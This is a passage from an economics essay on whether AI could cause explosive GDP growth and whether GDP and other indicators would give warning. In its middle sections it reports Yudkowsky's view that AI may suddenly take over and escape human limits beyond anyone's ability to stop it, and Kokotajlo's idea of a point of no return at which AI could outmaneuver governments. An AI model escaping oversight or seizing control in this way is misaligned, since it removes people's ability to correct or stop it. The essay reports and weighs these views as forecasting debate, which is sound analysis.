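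The assumption about spending is a version of Jones and Tonetti's weak-link argument, with things such as scarce land and personal care as the weak links. But weak links still allow a large one-time jump in output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, an unlimited supply of half the economy's tasks doubles output. If this took seven years, the economy would grow by more than 10 percent a year. Coey suggests that AI could also make people more productive at the remaining tasks. If it doubled their productivity at those tasks, output would quadruple, and growth over the same seven years would be 22 percent a year.

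That reply depends on the elasticity. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, unlimited supply of half the tasks raises output by only 35 percent, or 4.4 percent a year over seven years. That annual rate is close to Moll and Imas's baseline even before adding ordinary growth.

The case for fast growth is stronger on investment than on demand. Technology firms are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, but it is less clear who would buy the output. In the fastest models, businesses buy much of it as new machines. However, investors would pay for those machines only if they expected someone to buy what the machines eventually produce, and the models assume that someone will.

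Growth models usually leave out cyberattacks, and RAND's simulations assume safe AI. Cyberattacks would have to do a great deal of damage to prevent double-digit growth on their own. If the economy would otherwise grow by 20 percent, attacks would have to destroy more than 8 percent of output in a year to bring growth below 10 percent. The damage would also have to increase every year to keep growth that low, because a constant loss would lower the level of output but not its later growth rate. Smaller attacks could still slow growth if they made businesses afraid to use AI. Because so much damage would be needed, the fourth assumption is easier to satisfy than the others, unless a single attack could cause lasting damage to the whole economy.

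On research, optimists point to the feedback loop that produces a singularity within six years in Davidson and colleagues' example. However, AI Frontiers reports that as of May 2026, American patents per researcher had not clearly risen and drug approvals had not become faster. A stronger reply is that growth can reach double digits without any improvement in technology outside AI, as it does in GATE, where it reaches 23 percent.

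Not every model needs all five assumptions. Very fast improvement in one area can also make up for weakness in another, as full automation of software research does in Davidson and colleagues' example. This weakens Moll and Imas's argument that every assumption is necessary, though models that avoid one assumption often rely more heavily on the others.

The chance that all five assumptions hold also depends on how closely they are related. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding, independent of the others, the chance that all five hold would be about 17 percent. But AI that could automate nearly all research would probably also help companies build robots and automate other work. If some of the assumptions tend to hold or fail together, the chance that all five hold is higher than 17 percent.

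### A bet on the outcome

Moll has bet $40,000 on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the bettors agreed to in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if American real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent in a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, Moll and Andrew Ho (a different person from Potlogea's co-author) win. Imas is not part of the bet.

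The fast-growth side has staked $60,000 against $240,000, so its bet pays off on average if the probability of fast growth is above 20 percent. All five people could therefore think fast growth is unlikely and still disagree about the bet.

Growth counts only if output per person is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter a year or more earlier, so a recovery from a recession is not enough. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems as people.

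The bet is a weaker test of Moll and Imas's forecast than it appears. Moll would win if output per person grew by 12 percent every year through 2033, even though the forecast would then be badly wrong. The other side might lose even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. In that scenario, total output grows by 15.4 percent in the year to January 2030, but the population grows by about 0.6 percent, so output per person grows by only about 14.7 percent.

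## Whether GDP would give warning

Output per person will decide Moll's bet by the end of 2033, but governments and businesses would want to know sooner whether very fast growth is coming. GDP would give them time to prepare if the economy grew by 5 or 10 percent a year for several years before reaching 30 percent, but not if growth jumped from 3 percent to 100 percent. AI researchers have argued since 2018 about which is more likely.

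### Christiano's test

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over a four-year period that ended before the first one-year doubling began. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

World output has recently grown by about 3 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in 23 years. Doubling it in eight years would require growth of 9 percent a year, and doubling it in four, 19 percent. Christiano called his prediction "slow takeoff," although a four-year doubling would be faster than world output has ever grown.

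Christiano reasoned that developers try to make each AI system as useful as possible. Before anyone builds AI that can double output in a year, someone will probably have built a slightly worse version that is already very profitable. Investors would pay for that version instead of waiting. Christiano expected years to pass between AI that produces 50 percent growth and AI that produces 100 percent. He later gave about a 30 percent chance that output would double in one year without an earlier four-year doubling.

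Even if AI output grows smoothly, the test's result depends on how fast it grows. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace people perfectly and its output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from about the level of human output to three times that level. In the four years before that, AI output rose from almost nothing to match human output, which was also growing, so total output had already more than doubled.

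The next table extends this example to faster AI growth, with human output growing by 3 percent a year.

| AI output each year | Total growth two years before the first one-year doubling | Growth in the year just before it | Growth over the four years before it | Four-year doubling comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 23% | 52% | 119% | Yes |
| Grows fivefold | 8% | 28% | 49% | No |
| Grows tenfold | 4% | 14% | 26% | No |

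The dividing line is growth of about 3.2-fold a year. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI's value added grew more slowly than this between 2023 and 2025, while the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster. Even in the tenfold case, GDP would give some warning, but only a year or two.

GDP is also a poor measure of how capable AI has become. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged. People can then buy 82 percent more of everything with the same income. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper instead, they can buy 100 percent more. The second AI might be far more powerful, but the difference in output would be small.

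### Why GDP might barely move

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, expects world GDP to stay close to its usual growth path until AI abruptly takes over. He argues that regulation and slow adoption limit how much even very good technology can add to GDP. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if testing and approval take months. Laws that stop people from building more houses would also stop AI from building them. Perfect translation would remove only one of many barriers to trade and to hiring abroad.

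Yudkowsky also expects the most capable AI to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale. He thinks AI will escape these limits only once it no longer needs anyone's permission, and that by then people may be unable to stop it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether slightly worse AI would be almost as useful. Yudkowsky argues that a small change in design can add many abilities at once, since chimpanzees have brains similar to ours but never built anything like a nuclear plant. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for economic usefulness, whereas developers select AI for it.

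Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, and grows without limit if each leads to 1.001. But how fast it grows also depends on how long each round takes. Neutrons go through thousands of generations in a second, so a tiny excess has a large effect almost at once. If each round of AI research takes months, crossing the same threshold would at first change growth only slightly.

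Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of the forecast *AI 2027*, argued in 2020 that GDP is the wrong thing to watch. He was more concerned with the "point of no return," when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI may need different abilities to take control than to raise output, and those abilities could take different amounts of time to have an effect. An AI that cost $10,000 per hour of thinking might be able to outmaneuver a government but be too expensive for most ordinary work.

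Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still close to its old trend, and growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. The example shows that power can shift before output rises, though Kokotajlo acknowledges that such analogies are weak and that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates. European conquest also took centuries, and the people it affected could see it happening without GDP figures.

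Instead of GDP, Kokotajlo would watch how many developers are competing, whether people in charge recognize the risk, and whether there are smaller AI failures that resemble the dangerous ones.

### How these arguments look in late 2026

World output has not come close to doubling in eight years, so Christiano's test has no result yet. His reasoning also implied that AI would earn a lot of money well before it transformed the economy, and AI now earns a lot. In 2023, he guessed that general-purpose AI would earn about $1 billion that year and $10 billion a year within two or three years. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had combined annualized revenue of $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $131 billion by late autumn.

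Christiano also suggested how much this should count against a sudden takeoff. Because people who expected one had not said how much AI would earn beforehand, he spread their prediction evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from $10 million to $10 trillion a year. Revenue of $131 billion rules out about 69 percent of that range, which would cut the odds of a sudden takeoff by about two thirds.

A critic objected that a belief in sudden takeoff implies nothing about how much money weaker AI systems will earn, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how fast tritium decays. This is a fair reply to Christiano's arithmetic, but AI revenue is evidence against the view that AI would stay commercially unimportant until just before a takeover. That revenue is still far below the tens of trillions of dollars a year that Christiano expects before growth becomes explosive.

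The gap between AI's abilities and its effect on output supports Yudkowsky. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites the recent apparent resolution of a famous mathematics problem, Navier-Stokes, as an example of AI speeding up research. But it finds that AI's effect on the economy's productivity has been small so far. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

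However, slow adoption seems to explain more of the gap than regulation does. People use AI mostly for software and office work, which requires few permits, and firms could adopt it faster without any change in the law.

So far, AI has affected the national statistics mainly through spending on data centers. Carollo and colleagues report that the prices of inputs such as memory chips have risen sharply. Together with higher software prices, these increases have raised overall inflation.

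GDP cannot be used to test Kokotajlo's argument, because he claims that the danger could come while growth is still normal. Normal growth in 2026 is also weak evidence against fast growth later, because Korinek and colleagues' modest and extreme scenarios barely differ until 2027.

### Nordhaus's tests

Other statistics could show the change before GDP does. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out which ones should move if machines were about to drive very rapid growth. The table shows four of his tests, with a 2026 reading from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which has adopted three of them.

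| Statistic | Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Stanford's reading in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing down | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Rises toward 100% | Rising, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Information technology's share of capital | Rises until it dominates | Rising, but more than a century away | Mild evidence |
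| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Falling slowly | Not tracked |

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near and was unlikely before 2100. His data predated the recent growth in AI, and he projected slow trends forward. That method can show that the economy is not gradually approaching a singularity, but it would miss a sudden change of the kind Yudkowsky expects.

It is also unclear which way some of the statistics should move. Stanford leaves out the ratio of capital to output because it might rise at first, if machines multiply before they raise output much, and fall later, if they produce far more output per dollar of capital. In the simplest model of full automation, growth is fastest when this ratio is lowest, so a falling ratio could be a sign of faster growth.

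### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker, originally called the Takeoff Tracker, has 12 American indicators. The latest available readings, from July 1, 2026, are in the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026).

| Group | Neutral | Mild evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Total output, TFP, output per hour | – | – |
| Interest rates | – | Ten-year rate after inflation | – |
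| Capital's share of income | Supply chain for electronics, most capital-intensive supply chain | – | Whole economy |
| Types of capital | – | Computing and similar equipment as a share of business equipment, software as a share of software and research capital | Software and research as a share of all business capital |
| Energy | Total energy use | Electricity generation | – |

None of the indicators points away from a takeoff, but the lab sees no decisive evidence for one.

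Both "strong" readings reflect trends that began long before current AI. For each indicator, the lab estimates a trend from data up to 2019, takes its level in 2010 and simulates normal ups and downs around that level. The latest figure counts as mild evidence if it reaches the 80th percentile of the simulations and as strong evidence if it reaches the 95th. A series that has risen steadily for decades can therefore count as strong evidence without speeding up. The lab chose this method partly because it considers a persistent trend evidence in itself.

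The two supply-chain indicators test more directly whether machines can produce more machines without people. They measure the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital throughout its supply chain. A share of 100 percent would mean that production needed no human labor. In electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly.

Interest rates might give the earliest warning because they depend on what people expect. People who think they will soon be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must pay higher rates to attract savings. The tracker's interest rate indicator moved from neutral to mild between the tracker's launch in June and the July update. But rates also rise when governments borrow heavily or companies compete for money to build data centers, so higher rates don't show that investors expect explosive growth.

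Less than two weeks after the July update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement signed by sixteen Nobel laureates and other experts. It warns that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The warning is consistent with the tracker, which mostly measures effects that have already happened. The signatories want governments and companies to prepare for changes that haven't appeared yet.

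### Productivity and the labor share in 2026

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. This is near the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years.

Economists disagree about whether AI's effects are visible in recent data. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision to the official figures showed signs of gains from AI. Carollo and colleagues, who completed most of their analysis in June, think the recent rise in productivity growth mostly has causes that predate generative AI. An estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, reported by Quartz, puts AI's contribution to TFP at 0.01 percentage points.

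The timing supports the Federal Reserve economists' view, because productivity growth rose before most firms used AI and hasn't increased further as AI use has spread. But national productivity also depends on things like how busy firms are and which industries are hiring, and changes in these could easily hide a small gain from AI.

AI's effect may be clearer within industries. Since generative AI appeared, productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than it did before, and much faster than in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). AI may not be the only cause, because technology firms also cut staff after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The sector includes software publishing, data processing, film and telecommunications, but makes up only about a twentieth of GDP. If its productivity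 grew 6 percentage points faster than usual, the whole economy's growth would rise by only about 0.3 points.

Jobs data can be even more specific. *AI Economic Indicators* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) reports that, in a sample of 25,000 firms, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8 percent a year since ChatGPT's release in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2 percent a year in the least exposed. The difference is small for workers of all ages combined, and researchers disagree about how much of the decline among young workers is due to AI. One study attributes a similar pattern in hiring to remote work.

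Labor's share of income has also fallen. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the International Business Times reported that 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This figure is not comparable with the 60 percent labor share in Korinek and colleagues' model, partly because it excludes self-employment income, some of which is payment for work.

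The automation models predict a falling labor share, but this share has been declining for decades. Economists have also blamed the decline on import competition, weaker unions and the growing market power of large firms. The data center boom can lower the share without replacing any workers, because gross income includes the cost of equipment wearing out, and AI equipment wears out quickly.

A much faster fall in the labor share would be more informative. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, it drops by about 15 percentage points in three and a half years. None of these older causes would be likely to produce so fast a drop.

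### What happened with computers

Computers also spread for years before they had much visible effect on productivity. In 1987, Robert Solow joked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

The Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in 1994 that computers were improving very quickly, but that there were not yet enough of them to add much to growth. Computers made up only about 2 percent of business capital. A type of capital contributes to growth in proportion to its share of income, much as a sector does in proportion to its share of GDP. If computers earned 0.8 percent of national income and their quality-adjusted stock grew by 25 percent a year, they would have added 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which is close to what Oliner and Sichel found.

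Growth in output per hour rose from about 1.5 percent a year between the early 1970s and 1995 to nearly 3 percent between 1995 and 2004. In 2000, Oliner and Sichel estimated that information technology explained about two thirds of the initial acceleration, through using computers and producing them more efficiently.

Productivity growth then fell back to about 1.5 percent a year, but the nine years of faster growth had left output per hour about 14 percent above its old trend.

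Computers' contribution was small at first and later grew, so AI's weak effect on productivity today is little guide to its effect in ten years. But the acceleration in the late 1990s did not lead to an explosion, so a similar acceleration from AI would not show that an explosion was coming. AI could also reach a noticeable size sooner than computers did. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI's value added grew from about 0.15 to 0.8 percent of GDP in two years.

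### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. Firms have to train staff, organize their data and redesign their work before they benefit from the technology. Statisticians count the hours people spend on this but don't count most of the results as output.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of services a year. It assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. Measured output falls from $10 million to $9.5 million while total hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent.

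When the redesign is finished, the five return to their old jobs and everyone produces 10 percent more than before. Measured output rises to $11 million, 16 percent above its low point. The statistics first understate the company's productivity growth and then overstate it.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated how much of this investment had accompanied computer hardware and software. When they included it, American TFP at the end of 2017 was about 16 percent higher than the official figure.

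Many firms are now making similar changes for AI, so part of AI's effect could be hidden. But uncounted investment lowers measured growth only while it is increasing as a share of output. If that share rose from 0.5 to 1 percent in one year, measured productivity growth would be about half a percentage point too low that year. The understatement would end if the share then stayed at 1 percent.

The J-curve could therefore hide a modest gain from AI, but hardly explosive growth. For true growth of 30 percent to be measured as 2 percent, firms would have to put more than a fifth of their output into investment that GDP doesn't count, up from almost nothing the year before.
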